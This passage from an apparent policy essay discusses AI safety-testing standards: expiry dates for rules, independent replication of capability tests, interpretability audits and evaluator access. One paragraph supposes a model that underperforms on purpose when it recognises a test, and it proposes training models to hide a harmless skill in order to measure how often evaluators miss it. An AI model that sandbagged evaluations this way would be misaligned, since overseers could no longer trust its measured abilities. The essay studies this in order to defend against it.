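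If a safety standard has an expiry date, a busy committee might renew it without reading the evidence, or fail to agree on a replacement and leave no rule at all. The 1993 HTML draft expired, and browser makers carried on as before. Developers who found a safety rule inconvenient might prefer a deadlock. The committee could discourage this by setting stricter requirements that take effect if the rule expires without a replacement. For example, each new model might need a separate outside review until the committee agreed on new tests. Developers who wanted quick releases would then have a reason to help finish the revision.

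The best draft would probably combine the second and third versions. It would impose a permanent duty to show that a model does not give attackers dangerous help, and set expiry dates for the tests that count as evidence. The European Code does part of this by requiring state-of-the-art methods, but it does not set expiry dates for individual tests.

### Substitutes for a second implementation

For a safety test, the nearest equivalent of the IETF's two-implementations rule is to give the written procedure and the same model to an outside evaluator who has not seen how the developer ran the test. Suppose the developer reports 12 solved tasks out of 40 and the evaluator reports 25. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the procedure has probably left something out, such as which tools the model may use or how hard the tester should try to get it to solve the tasks. If the evaluator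 reports 15, the difference could easily be chance, and the developer and evaluator should run more tasks before they change the procedure.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, is closely related to safety testing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. A standards committee that had read only one of the first two studies might have confidently adopted its method. Lan and colleagues want researchers to publish replications and failed results on a shared platform and to turn the practices that survive into guidelines, which nobody should trust until people have tested and refined them.

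But replication shows only that a test is repeatable. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, the developer and the evaluator may both count 12 solved tasks and both underestimate its ability. Evaluators therefore also need to know how often the test misses an ability the model has. To measure this, a developer could train several models to hide a harmless skill, such as translating an invented language, and mix them with models that lack the skill. If evaluators who did not know which models were which found the skill in only 6 of the 10 that had it, the committee would know that the procedure was unreliable. This would be the closest equivalent to loading a boiler joint until it breaks, but it would still be imperfect, because a model trained to hide a skill may hide it differently from one that learned to do so by itself.

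Shared testing tools would make replication cheaper. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers fund them through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already writes AI benchmarks, so that different evaluators' results are comparable. But evaluators who share tools also share the tools' faults, as MCP's servers shared the faults of the official kits, so at least one evaluator should build its own version of the tools from the written procedure.

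All of these checks depend on access, which developers currently grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues, who describe this arrangement, propose tying access to multi-year funding commitments so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either one. The checks also take time, and under Hassabis's plan outside testers would have at most 30 days before release. They could repeat a set of 40 hacking tasks in that time, but they might not be able to find out why their results differed from the developer's.
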